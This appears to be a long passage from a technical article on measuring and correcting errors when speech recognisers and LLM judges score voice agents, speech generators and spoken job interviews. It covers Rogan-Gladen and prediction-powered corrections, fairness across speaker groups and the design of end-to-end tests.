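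With ten recordings, both versions of the combination lowered the average WER across the three graders from 1.83% to 1.61%. Large Distil-Whisper alone did equally well on that average, but the combination did better with HuBERT, the grader from outside both selectors' families. With HuBERT, the average-rank version had a WER of 1.60%, compared with 1.68% for large Distil-Whisper and 1.72% for wav2vec 2.0.

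Yu and Kang also advise developers to report WERs from at least two recogniser families that don't share training origins. That is sensible, but the recognisers need to differ in more than name, because the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT graders agreed so closely that reporting both would add little to reporting one. The study used one speech generator, one collection of read English and no human listeners, so it can't show which selector's choices people would find clearest.

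Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, ran three recognisers on synthetic speech and on human recordings of the same sentences to find out how much of a speech generator's measured error comes from the grader. On human audiobook recordings, the grader, OWSM, missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones. On a second collection with more names and numbers, it missed 66.7% of the very rare words. A test with many unusual names could therefore make a good speech generator look bad.

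Borodin and colleagues then counted a word as an error only if at least one recogniser transcribed it correctly from the human recording and none did from any synthetic version. On very rare words in the audiobook sentences, this rule lowered the error rate from 10.1% to 3.4% for F5-TTS and from 13.4% to 4.7% for Kokoro, another generator. Some of the drop is automatic, because three recognisers have more chances than one to get a word right. Some of the remaining errors are harmless spelling differences, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy".

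Ignoring every word that the grader misses in human speech would be a simpler correction, but Borodin and colleagues show that it is biased because it removes the words that speech generators most often get wrong. The other two recognisers found synthesis errors in 3.9 to 6.0% of the ignored words, but in only 0.2 to 0.3% of the words kept. The rule also keeps many false errors, since at least one of the other recognisers correctly transcribed about half of the supposed errors that remained.

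### Mistakes that the transcript hides

A recogniser can also make a speech generator look too good by correcting its mistakes in the transcript, just as language learners got credit for grammar they hadn't used. Luo and Wan (2026), in *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors in Chinese News*, studied text whose correct reading depends on the context. In a snooker report, for example, the software read the score "13-11" aloud as a range, "from 13 to 11". The recogniser wrote "13-11", so the transcript matched the original text and the mistake went undetected.

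Luo and Wan chose 110 high-risk news items, generated speech with Xiaomi's MiMo and had people listen to it. MiMo misread 55 of the items. For 46 of these, at least one recogniser still produced the correct text, so only nine mistakes were visible in every transcript. Because the items were high-risk, these figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary news. When Luo and Wan cut out the misread phrase and transcribed it alone, 18 of the 46 hidden mistakes became visible, which suggests that the surrounding sentence had led the recogniser to the expected text.

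Luo and Wan collected 97 recordings in which one of two speech generators had made a mistake and a recogniser had hidden it by transcribing the correct text. They then tried two other recognisers on the same recordings. Qwen3-ASR, which is built on a language model, also hid the mistake in 40 of them, and Paraformer did so in two. As with learners' grammar, the recogniser that follows the sound more closely is better for finding mistakes. An audio judge might also detect them.

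### Does noise removal help?

Recognisers also grade speech enhancement, which is software that removes noise from recordings. In *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), the researchers asked 20 people to transcribe noisy recordings and versions cleaned by five enhancement systems. They then compared the people's accuracy with that of seven recognisers. These are the word accuracies, which are 100% minus the WER, for the listeners and four of the recognisers:

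| Transcribed by | Noisy recordings | Best enhancement system | Worst enhancement system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 85.6 | 81.2 | 69.0 |
| QuartzNet | 58.2 | 72.7 | 59.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 70.2 | 81.1 | 68.5 |
| Parakeet | 95.0 | 89.8 | 73.4 |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo | 94.1 | 91.4 | 77.9 |

QuartzNet recognised speech more accurately after processing by each of the five systems, but the listeners did worse with all five than with the untouched noisy recordings. The choice of recogniser can therefore reverse the conclusion about whether the software helps.

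Parakeet and the Whisper models ranked the recordings almost exactly as the listeners did. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute this to large amounts of noisy training data and to the language patterns the models learned. But those strengths also make the models poor measures of how much noise remains. Parakeet's accuracy fell by 2 points from clean to noisy recordings, while the listeners' fell by 9.5. A recogniser like Parakeet is better for predicting whether people will understand the speech, but a developer who wants to know how much noise is left needs a different measure.

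Developers usually remove punctuation before computing WER, and keeping it can also change the rankings. De Oliveira and colleagues tested this on many random resamples of 676 recordings. Keeping punctuation changed the order of the enhancement systems in 18.6% of the resamples with QuartzNet and 16.6% with wav2vec 2.0. Neither recogniser outputs punctuation, so a correct word counts as an error if a comma follows it in the reference transcript. This lowered accuracy by about 10 points overall, and a system could lose more than the others if more of its correctly recognised words came before punctuation marks.

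Some datasets have no human transcripts, so a developer might use the recogniser's own transcript of the clean recording as the reference. Doing so changed the order of the systems in 16.9% of the resamples with QuartzNet and 18.9% with wav2vec 2.0. It also raised measured accuracy by about 2 points, because a mistake the recogniser makes on both the clean and enhanced recordings counts as correct. The order stayed the same in most resamples, so the main risk is misordering systems whose scores are already close.

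Transcribers that get stuck repeating words can distort an average much more. One of Whisper's transcripts repeated words so many times that its accuracy was −2,061%. De Oliveira and colleagues counted negative accuracies as zero. Without that rule, the correlation between a small English Whisper model's results and the listeners' results across recording conditions fell from 0.99 to 0.50.

### Customer-service agents

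A voice agent has to listen as well as speak, so its own recognition errors are part of its performance. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, studied 242 retail and telecom conversations. The agents often misrecognised names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. In telecom calls, agents got phone numbers wrong even when customers gave them in the requested format, which led to repeated questions and transfers to human staff. Some agents couldn't recover even when customers spelled out their names.

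Three people and two language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored the conversations on measures such as efficiency and safety. For retail, one person's average scores correlated at 0.91 with GPT-4.1's and 0.94 with GPT-5's. For telecom, the correlations were only 0.30 and 0.59.

Even the retail figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Each correlation compares averages on ten measures, so it doesn't show whether a judge and a person agreed about a particular call. One measure also inflates the correlations because it is a number of turns, averaging about 2.5 in the human scores, while the other nine lie between 0 and 1. Without that measure, the published averages give correlations of about 0.70 and 0.76.

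The AI judges were much more lenient than people about what happened after a recognition error. In telecom calls, the average human score for reaching the customer's goal after such an error was 0.05, compared with 0.27 from GPT-4.1 and 0.32 from GPT-5. The people compared each conversation with a version showing how it should have gone, which makes a wrong email address easy to spot. In a transcript alone, a wrong address can look as plausible as the right one.

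Singh and colleagues advise adding a second pass of human scoring for this measure and for the number of turns an agent needs to recover from an error, because the three human scorers disagreed most on these two. In one set of telecom calls, the scorers' average recovery times were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns. Singh and colleagues also recommend clearer scoring rules, which are probably needed because people who define recovery differently will keep disagreeing. A second pass over the same faulty transcript would also not reveal the transcript's errors.

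### Separating the agent's errors from the evaluator's

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel order 4150. If the agent mishears the number as "4115" and cancels the wrong order, its score should fall. If the agent cancels the right order but the evaluator's recogniser transcribes the number as "4115", the agent's score should not change. However, a judge that reads only the evaluator's transcript may penalise the agent for the recogniser's error.

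The agent's actions can help separate the two. An evaluator that knows which order the customer meant can check whether the agent cancelled that one. τ-Voice does this by comparing the final records with the correct ones. Artificial Analysis also runs a test in which an agent phones a simulated customer to collect one missing detail, such as an email address or a medication. The agent passes only if the value it enters matches the record under three different sound conditions, so the evaluator doesn't need to transcribe anything.

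Checking actions is harder when real people make the calls, because they may not say exactly what the test expects. In its live tests, Artificial Analysis tells the judge to require exact matches for numbers, dates and anything the caller spelled out. If a name that nobody spelled out differs slightly from the transcript, the judge should not count that difference alone as a failure. This protects agents from the evaluator's errors, but it can also excuse an agent that misheard the name. Checking actions also misses some spoken errors. For example, an agent can book the right appointment and then tell the customer the wrong time, which the evaluator can detect only from the speech.

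Related recognisers could also hide the agent's own errors. If the agent and the evaluator use the same recogniser, both may transcribe the customer's "4150" as "4115". The agent then cancels the wrong order, but the judge marks this as correct because it matches the evaluator's transcript. An agent whose unrelated recogniser transcribed the number correctly would appear to have made a mistake.

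## Correcting scores with a human-labelled sample

An operator who can't prevent a chain's errors can often still correct the averages it produces, such as a group's pass rate or a voice agent's success rate. The correction requires a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the chain have scored. The sample shows how often the chain is wrong, and the operator uses those error rates in a formula to adjust the average of a much larger set that no person has checked.

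*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for judges that label each response correct or incorrect. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published its central formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues tested the method on text, but it also works for speech if the error rates cover the recogniser's mistakes as well as the judge's.

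### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let t be the share of responses that truly deserve to pass, q1 the chain's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The chain passes a share q1 of the good responses and wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is

p = q1 × t + (1 − q0) × (1 − t) = (q0 + q1 − 1)t + (1 − q0)

Subtracting 1 − q0 from both sides and dividing by q0 + q1 − 1 gives the correction:

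t = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the formula corrects the observed 76% to (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 80% and the observed 48% to 40%. This restores the full 40-point difference.

The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that passes good and bad responses equally often. At zero, the observed rate contains no information about the true one, and the formula is undefined.

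Lee and colleagues show that, without a correction, the observed rate is too high when t is below (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1) and too low when t is above it. For an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, this threshold is 75%. The evaluator would overrate a voice agent that succeeds half the time and underrate one that succeeds 90% of the time.

### Two groups with different error rates

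The correction can make a comparison between groups worse if the error rates come from the wrong place. In this invented example, two groups of equal size both have a true pass rate of 70%. On ASR transcripts, the chain has a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.90 for group A, and 0.80 and 0.92 for group B, because the recogniser loses more of what group B's good candidates say. (The gaps are calculated before rounding.)

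| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |
| Observed pass rate | 68.1% | 58.4% | 9.7 |
| Corrected with pooled error rates (0.865 and 0.91) | 76.3% | 63.7% | 12.5 |
| Corrected with error rates from clean transcripts (0.95 and 0.90) | 68.4% | 56.9% | 11.4 |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0 |

An operator gets the pooled rates by measuring errors on a calibration set that mixes the two groups. The two corrected figures average exactly 70%, so the overall pass rate is right, but the false gap between the groups is larger than it was before correction.

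*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains why. It compares AI models instead of groups of speakers, but the algebra is the same. If the formula uses the same error rates for both groups, q0 cancels out of the difference, and the corrected gap is the observed gap divided by J. Here that is 9.7 / 0.775 = 12.5. An imperfect evaluator has a J below 1, so a shared correction always widens the gap. That is appropriate when the chain makes errors at the same rates for both groups, because those errors have shrunk a real difference. In this example, the correction magnifies a difference that the errors created.

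The rates from clean transcripts also fail, because they were measured on careful human transcripts and so leave out the recogniser's errors. Correcting with them puts Group B 1.5 points further from the truth than making no correction. An operator could easily make this mistake with a judge whose developers had validated it only on written text.

Fiedler also derives the size of the error from using borrowed rates:

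bias = [t × (own q1 − borrowed q1) − (1 − t) × (own q0 − borrowed q0)] / borrowed J

Using the pooled rates makes group A's rate too high by (0.7 × 0.065 + 0.3 × 0.01) / 0.775, or 6.3 points, and group B's rate too low by the same amount.

Fiedler recommends checking that the evaluator has a similar J for two models before sharing error rates between them. This check is useful, but it is safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately, because differences in them can cancel out in J. For example, if sensitivity and specificity are 0.9 and 0.8 for one group and 0.8 and 0.9 for another, J is 0.7 for both. If 70% of each group should pass, the observed pass rates are 69% and 59%, and correcting them with pooled error rates widens that false gap from 10 points to 14.3. A speaking test could produce this pattern if the recogniser repaired one group's grammar and dropped words from the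 other group's speech.

Fiedler's case study shows how badly borrowed rates can do on real data. Judges read two language models' reasoning on multiple-choice exam questions and decided whether it led to the right answer. In biology, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But the judge Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points:

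| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting Gemma's score with the judge's error rates for Qwen gave a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction. Using each model's own rates avoided that error, but the interval was too wide to be useful because the judge's J for Gemma's answers was only about 0.09. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points.

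### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected rate is uncertain because the operator has scored a limited number of responses and has estimated the error rates from an even smaller calibration set. Lee and colleagues combine these sources of uncertainty:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + t² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] / J²

Here n is the number of responses that only the chain has scored, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of truly good and truly bad responses in the calibration set. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of the estimate. (Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make it more reliable for small samples.)

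Scoring more responses by machine is inexpensive and shrinks the first term, but the other two shrink only when people label more responses. Dividing by J² widens the interval when the evaluator is weak. The observed rate moves by only J points for every point of change in the true rate, so the formula multiplies changes in the observed rate by 1/J to recover the true rate, which multiplies the random error by the same factor. If J falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the interval is twice as wide even if the terms in the brackets stay the same.

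Suppose the chain in the example scores 1,000 people in each group, and the calibration set has 100 more from each, 70 good and 30 bad. Using each group's own error rates, the corrected pass rate has a margin of ±7.3 points for group A and ±10.8 for group B, and the gap between them has a margin of ±13. The correction gives the right answer on average, but a single study of this size couldn't distinguish between equal groups and a real gap of 12 points. Even with unlimited machine scoring, reducing the margin on the gap to ±5 points would take about 560 human-labelled recordings from each group.

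The operator could instead ignore the chain and report the share of the 100 labelled people who passed. That figure has a margin of 9 points, which is smaller than the margin on the corrected figure for group B. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 0.854 for the correction to beat human labels alone, and even that is enough only when the true rate is close to 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI responses, met this condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did meet it. Newer judges may meet it more often, but in a chain the transcript limits how high the sensitivity can be.

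A correction can also add more random error than the bias it removes. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes for calibration. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never ranked all six correctly, while the corrected scores did in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, whose raw scores were already nearly right, the correction reduced the share of fully correct rankings from 86% to 46%. When they used 40% of the votes for calibration, the correction raised the share from 61% to 75%.

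Some operators need a yes-or-no decision instead of an estimate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for certifying that a system's failure rate is below a limit. Suppose a company wants to show that a voice agent fails on fewer than 25% of calls, using a chain that flags 90% of failed calls and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If the agent failed on exactly 25% of calls, the chain would flag 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 30% of them all.

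If the company knew those error rates exactly and scored 10,000 calls, it could certify an agent with an estimated failure rate of up to 24.1%, with a 5% risk of certifying one that is exactly at the limit. If it had estimated the rates from 100 labelled calls, 25 of them failures, Feng and colleagues' formula would require an estimated failure rate below 18.8%. They call the loss from estimating the rates the "Oracle Gap". With only the 100 human labels, the cutoff would be about 17.9%, so the 10,000 extra calls would raise it by only about 0.9 percentage points.

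### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a different correction that doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It adds the chain's average error in the calibration set to the chain's average on everything else:

corrected average = chain's average + average of (human score − chain's score) in the calibration set

In the calibration set for group B, human labellers pass 70% of the recordings and the chain passes 58.4%, so the average difference is 11.6 points. Adding this difference to the chain's 58.4% pass rate on the remaining recordings gives 70%. The same calculation works for scores from 0 to 100.

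The Rogan-Gladen formula is less convenient for scores with many levels, because it requires the probability of mistaking each level for each of the others. For a test with six grades, that means estimating 30 separate rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that gave too many middle grades. With 200 calibration items, the correction brought the estimated frequencies of most grades closer to the true ones. They suggest merging rare grades when there are too few examples of each.

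Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, improved PPI by letting the method decide how much to rely on the machine's scores:

corrected average = human average in the calibration set + λ × (chain's average on the other recordings − chain's average in the calibration set)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 gives the average of the human labels alone. The method chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. When the evaluator is nearly useless, λ is close to zero, so the interval is about as wide as it would be with human labels only, whereas the Rogan-Gladen interval becomes very wide.

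These are the margins of error for the two-group example, again with 1,000 machine-scored people and 100 labelled people in each group, calculated from variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, and in Lee and colleagues:

| Method | Group A | Group B | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±9.0 | ±9.0 | ±12.7 |
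| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.3 | ±10.8 | ±13.0 |
| PPI | ±6.2 | ±8.2 | ±10.3 |
| PPI++ | ±5.6 | ±6.9 | ±8.9 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, when the calibration set is a random sample of the same data, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the evaluator is perfect. This is because Rogan-Gladen takes only error rates from the calibration set, while PPI also uses the number of people in it who deserved to pass.

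In their simulations, the difference was largest for poor judges. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, using 10% of the votes for calibration and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 0.76 to 0.96 in width with Rogan-Gladen, most of the possible range from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++.

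But the precision of those PPI++ intervals comes almost entirely from the human votes. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would alone give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges were so weak on this task, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, that their votes on the other 90% added almost nothing, and a better statistical method can't extract information that their scores don't contain.

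PPI also needs a separate calibration set for each group. If the operator pools the two groups, the average difference is 6.75 points, and adding it to both groups' scores leaves the false gap at 9.7 points. This is better than the 12.5 points from a pooled Rogan-Gladen correction, but only because the true gap is zero. In the example where the evaluator had the same error rates for both groups and the true gap was 40 points, pooled PPI would leave the gap at 28 points, while Rogan-Gladen would restore it to 40.

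### When the calibration set differs from the recordings

PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen, but it needs a calibration set with the same mix of good and bad responses as the full set. An operator might deliberately collect equal numbers of each to measure sensitivity and specificity equally well. For group B, half of the calibration set would deserve to pass and the chain would pass 44%, an average difference of 6 points. PPI would then give 58.4 + 6 = 64.4% instead of 70%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 70%, because the chain's error rates on good and bad responses would be the same as before.

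Statisticians call this label shift, and Lee and colleagues' main argument for Rogan-Gladen is that label shift does not bias it. They simulated a test set in which half the responses were correct, and varied the share of correct responses in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased. With the simulation's sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7, PPI would be wrong by 10 points at either extreme.

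Weighting can fix PPI too, if the operator knows how likely each recording was to enter the calibration set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a version that gives more weight to the kinds of responses that people labelled less often. An operator who reuses last year's calibration set won't know those probabilities.

Neither method works if the chain's error rates differ between the calibration set and the candidates being scored. Suppose half of group B's good candidates have a mild accent, for which the sensitivity is 0.9, and half have a strong accent, for which it is 0.7. If only people with mild accents volunteer for the calibration set, Rogan-Gladen gives a pass rate of 61.5% and PPI gives 63%, but the true rate is 70%. A new recogniser, a noisier phone line or different interview questions could cause the same problem. For speech, a change in error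 rates seems at least as likely as a change in the mix of good and bad answers, so Lee and colleagues' argument for Rogan-Gladen is weaker for a chain than for a judge of text.

Weighting can sometimes help here too. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies judges moved from one subject area to another, sets out two conditions for it to work. Responses with the same measured features and machine score must be equally likely to be good in the calibration set and the new set, and every kind of response in the new set must also occur in the calibration set. An operator whose calibration set includes a few strongly accented speakers can therefore give them more weight, but weighting can't correct for having none.

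Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing an old calibration before reusing it. They first learn how a judge's scores relate to trusted scores, then collect a few trusted scores for each new AI system, time period or group of users. If the average error after calibration differs significantly from zero, the operator should recalibrate or decline to report an absolute score. In their test on 4,961 prompts, with GPT-5 providing the trusted scores, the calibration worked for several ordinary systems but failed for one designed to be unhelpful. They detected the failure with this check.

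Smaller failures are much harder to catch. In the two-group example, a pooled PPI correction leaves group B's pass rate 4.85 points too low. A check on 100 labelled recordings from group B would detect this only about a quarter of the time, and it would need about 500 recordings to detect it 80% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan also warn that an average error of zero doesn't rule out errors within subgroups.

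### More groups, fewer labels in each

Group labels such as "native speaker" predict a chain's errors only roughly, because the errors also depend on the microphone, the length of the answer and the speaker's voice. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing responses by whatever affects the judge, correcting each part with its own error rates and then averaging the results. For a chain, the recogniser's confidence score would be a natural choice because every recording has one. Chen and colleagues give a formula that lets the expected human score depend on each response's features, but they leave developing it and dealing with changing data to future work.

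Every division also leaves fewer human labels in each cell. Two groups with three confidence levels make six cells, so 600 labelled recordings provide only 100 per cell, which was too few for a useful comparison in the example above.

One remedy is to use information from other groups. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, correct each average separately and then pull the noisy ones towards a reference value based on the machine's predictions. This lowers the total error across many groups, but *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) notes that this method can invalidate the inference for any single group.

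That is a serious drawback for fairness testing. Suppose the right adjustment is 2 points for most accents and 11.6 points for a small group with few labels. Pulling that group's adjustment halfway towards 2 reduces it to 6.8 points, so a true pass rate of 70% is estimated as 65.2%. The method would do well on average and still underestimate the pass rate of the group whose speech the recogniser transcribes worst. To check whether that group is being treated fairly, an operator has little choice but to label more of its recordings.

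### Biased labels and individual scores

Both corrections rely on the human scores being correct. If the raters wrongly fail one in ten of group B's good candidates and make no other mistakes, they pass 63% of the group instead of 70%. A perfect correction then returns 63%, and the operator reports a seven-point gap that comes entirely from the raters' mistakes. Raters who read the ASR transcript instead of listening would cause a similar problem, because the same transcription errors would affect their scores and the chain would look accurate on the calibration set.

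*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) warns that correcting labels carelessly could increase inequality. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) found that measured gaps between groups are sensitive to label errors, particularly for minority groups. A confidence interval doesn't account for label errors because it covers only sampling uncertainty, so more labels from the same raters would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

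Even with perfect human labels, correcting the average doesn't change anyone's result. Of 1,000 people in group B, 700 deserve to pass, but the chain fails 140 of them. It also passes 24 of the 300 who should fail. The correction shows that 116 more people should pass, but not which ones. If the operator passed 116 of the failed candidates at random, about 39 of them would deserve it and 77 would not. The group's pass rate would then be right, but about 101 people would have wrongly failed and another 101 would have wrongly passed.

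Adjusting the scores themselves helps a little more. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects judges that compare two answers and output a confidence that people would prefer the first. The method divides each group of comparisons into bands of similar confidence and measures the average error in each band, because a judge that is overconfident in one band and underconfident in another can look unbiased overall. The correction limits the average error in every band, and it reduced known biases on five benchmarks. In interviews, a similar method could raise the scores of group B's borderline candidates. But it can't distinguish a candidate who gave a weak answer from one in the same group with the same score whose good answer was garbled by the recogniser.

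To find those people, someone has to listen to the recordings. In the example, reviewing all 416 failed candidates in group B would find the 140 who deserved to pass, or about one in three. Reviewing all 319 in group A would find 49, or about one in six or seven. An employer with limited time would therefore correct more mistakes per hour by starting with group B, although the 49 candidates in group A deserve a review just as much.

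## Testing the whole chain, from recording to decision

A developer who tests a recogniser and a judge separately, reporting a WER for one and a correlation with human scores on clean text for the other, learns little about how well the whole chain works. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict on 5% of reference transcripts, and switching to ASR transcripts changes 5% of its verdicts. The chain's accuracy could be anywhere from 90%, if every change spoils a correct verdict, to 100%, if every change fixes a wrong one. The changes could also be concentrated in one group, affecting half the members of a group that makes up a tenth of the candidates.

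Booth and colleagues describe a scoring system as a series of noisy messages. Each step can lose relevant information, which they call deficiency, or add irrelevant information, which they call contamination. In a fluency test, a transcript can omit a hesitation (deficiency) or include a sentence the speaker never said (contamination). Testing a judge only on clean text leaves out both kinds of error.

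### A design for the test

No published standard seems to cover the whole test. Its core is Hickman and colleagues' comparison of human and ASR transcripts of the same interviews, and the methods for human scoring come from educational and employment testing. Combining these with the flip rates and repeat run described below is a proposal.

1. Choose people at random within each group from the recordings that the chain really receives. Keep the recordings with blank or garbled transcripts.
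2. Have at least two trained raters score each original recording separately, without seeing a transcript or a machine score.
3. Have other people write the reference transcripts from the audio alone. They should keep hesitations and grammar mistakes if these can affect the score.
4. Run the judge on the ASR transcript and the reference transcript of each recording, with the same instructions and settings.
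5. Run the judge a second time on the reference transcripts, to see how many verdicts change when the text doesn't.

The raters mustn't see the machine's output because a person who has just seen a score of 85 may give a similar one, which would make the chain look more accurate than it is. Similarly, the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures say that when employers check a hiring test against ratings of employees' work, the test scores must not influence those ratings (Code of Federal Regulations, 2000). Transcribers should start from a blank page for the same reason, since Harrington and colleagues missed errors when they corrected a recogniser's output.

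These invented results are for 430 people in each group, with a pass mark of 60 out of 100:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Judge's average on reference transcripts | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| Judge's average on ASR transcripts | 63.5 | 60.0 |
| Transcription effect | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Judge's remaining error | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| People who pass on the reference transcript but fail on the ASR transcript | 12 | 34 |
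| People who fail on the reference transcript but pass on the ASR transcript | 9 | 9 |
| Flip rate | 4.9% | 10.0% |

The raters found the groups equally good, but the chain scores group B 3.5 points lower. Transcription causes 1.5 points of that gap and the judge causes 2, so more than half the gap would remain even with a perfect recogniser.

The flip rate is the share of people whose pass-or-fail decision depends on which transcript the judge reads. Some flips come from the judge's own inconsistency, so the design includes a second run. If that run changes 3% of the verdicts in each group, inconsistency could explain well over half of group A's flips but less than a third of group B's. The direction of the flips also matters. Overall, transcription reduces the number of passes by 25 in group B but by only three in group A.

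Flip rates can mislead when the groups' scores are at different distances from the pass mark. Suppose transcription lowers every score by exactly 3 points, and scores have a standard deviation of 10. In a group that averages 60 on reference transcripts, about 12% of people drop below the pass mark. In a group that averages 75, about 5% do, although both groups lost the same number of points. An operator therefore needs both the transcription effect and the flip rate, and should recalculate the flip rate if the pass mark changes.

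### How many recordings

The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the two flip rates being compared. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size p1 − p2. For flip rates of 5% and 10%, n is about 430 people per group. For 5% and 7%, it is about 2,200.

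Few employers will find 430 deaf candidates. But a small sample can still reveal a severe problem, since about 46 people per group are enough to distinguish a 5% flip rate from a 25% one. A vendor could also pool recordings from several employers if those employers use the same questions and the same chain.

Comparing groups' average scores takes fewer people than comparing their flip rates. If the effect of transcription on each person's score has a standard deviation of 5 points, about 100 people per group are enough to detect a 2-point difference between the groups' averages.

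These numbers count people, not answers, because one person's answers tend to contain similar errors. If each person gives four answers, and the effects of transcription on those answers correlate at 0.5, the test needs 2.5 times as many answers for the same precision, or about 1,075 answers from 269 people instead of one answer each from 430 people.

### When the human raters disagree

Human scores contain random error, which can make a chain look less accurate than it is. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, puts the reliability between human raters at about 0.60. At that level, even a perfect scoring system would often disagree with a single rater.

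Testing specialists adjust for this with the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), one of the subjects of a chapter by Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2020), *Assessing Scoring Accuracy and Assessment Accuracy for Spoken Responses*. It compares the machine's scores with true scores, meaning the averages that a very large number of similar raters would give:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against true scores) / (variance of true scores)

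A value of 1 means the machine reproduces the true scores exactly, and 0 means it does no better than giving everyone the average score.

Nobody can observe the true scores, but two independent ratings of each recording are enough to estimate PRMSE. Half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates V, the error variance of a single rating. The average of two ratings has an error variance of V/2, so

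PRMSE = 1 − (MSE − V/2) / (S − V/2)

where MSE is the machine's mean squared error against the raters' average, and S is the variance of that average.

Suppose single ratings have a variance of 100 and a reliability of 0.60. Then V is 40 and S is 80. If the machine's MSE is 35, the unadjusted figure is 1 − 35/80 = 0.56, while PRMSE is 1 − 15/60 = 0.75.

The adjustment matters most when raters find one group harder to score. If V is 60 for group B and the machine is just as close to the true scores, S rises to 90 and MSE to 45. The unadjusted figure falls to 0.50, which looks like worse performance for group B, but PRMSE is still 0.75. The operator has to estimate V separately for each group to see this.

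### When the raters penalise an accent

PRMSE removes only random error, so it can't correct for a penalty that all the raters apply to an accent. Booth and colleagues recommend training raters to a common standard, using a diverse panel, monitoring agreement and removing raters whose scores are outliers. But monitoring agreement won't reveal a prejudice that most of the panel shares, and removing outliers could exclude the one rater who doesn't share it.

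To check directly whether speakers' voices affect their content scores, the operator can randomly assign raters either to hear each answer or to read its reference transcript, and have both sets score only the content. If group B gets lower scores from the listeners than from the readers, and group A doesn't, the voice is probably affecting the scores. The operator can then use the readers' scores as the standard for content and keep the listeners' scores for delivery. This reduces bias but doesn't rule it out, because readers can still be prejudiced against dialect grammar.

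An employer could test the chain without interview ratings by comparing its scores with later results at work. The Uniform Guidelines allow measures such as production rate, error rate and length of service. But Campion reports that machine scores typically correlate with job performance at only about 0.20 before statistical corrections. By a standard approximation, distinguishing a correlation of 0.20 in one group from 0.10 in another would take about 1,500 people per group. All of them would have to be hires, so the test would miss good candidates whom the chain rejected.

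### When to repeat the test

A result applies only to the combination of recogniser, judge, prompt, microphone and population tested. Metzger and colleagues found that a new recogniser can be better on average but worse for one accent. Rewording a prompt can also change how a judge treats a garbled sentence.

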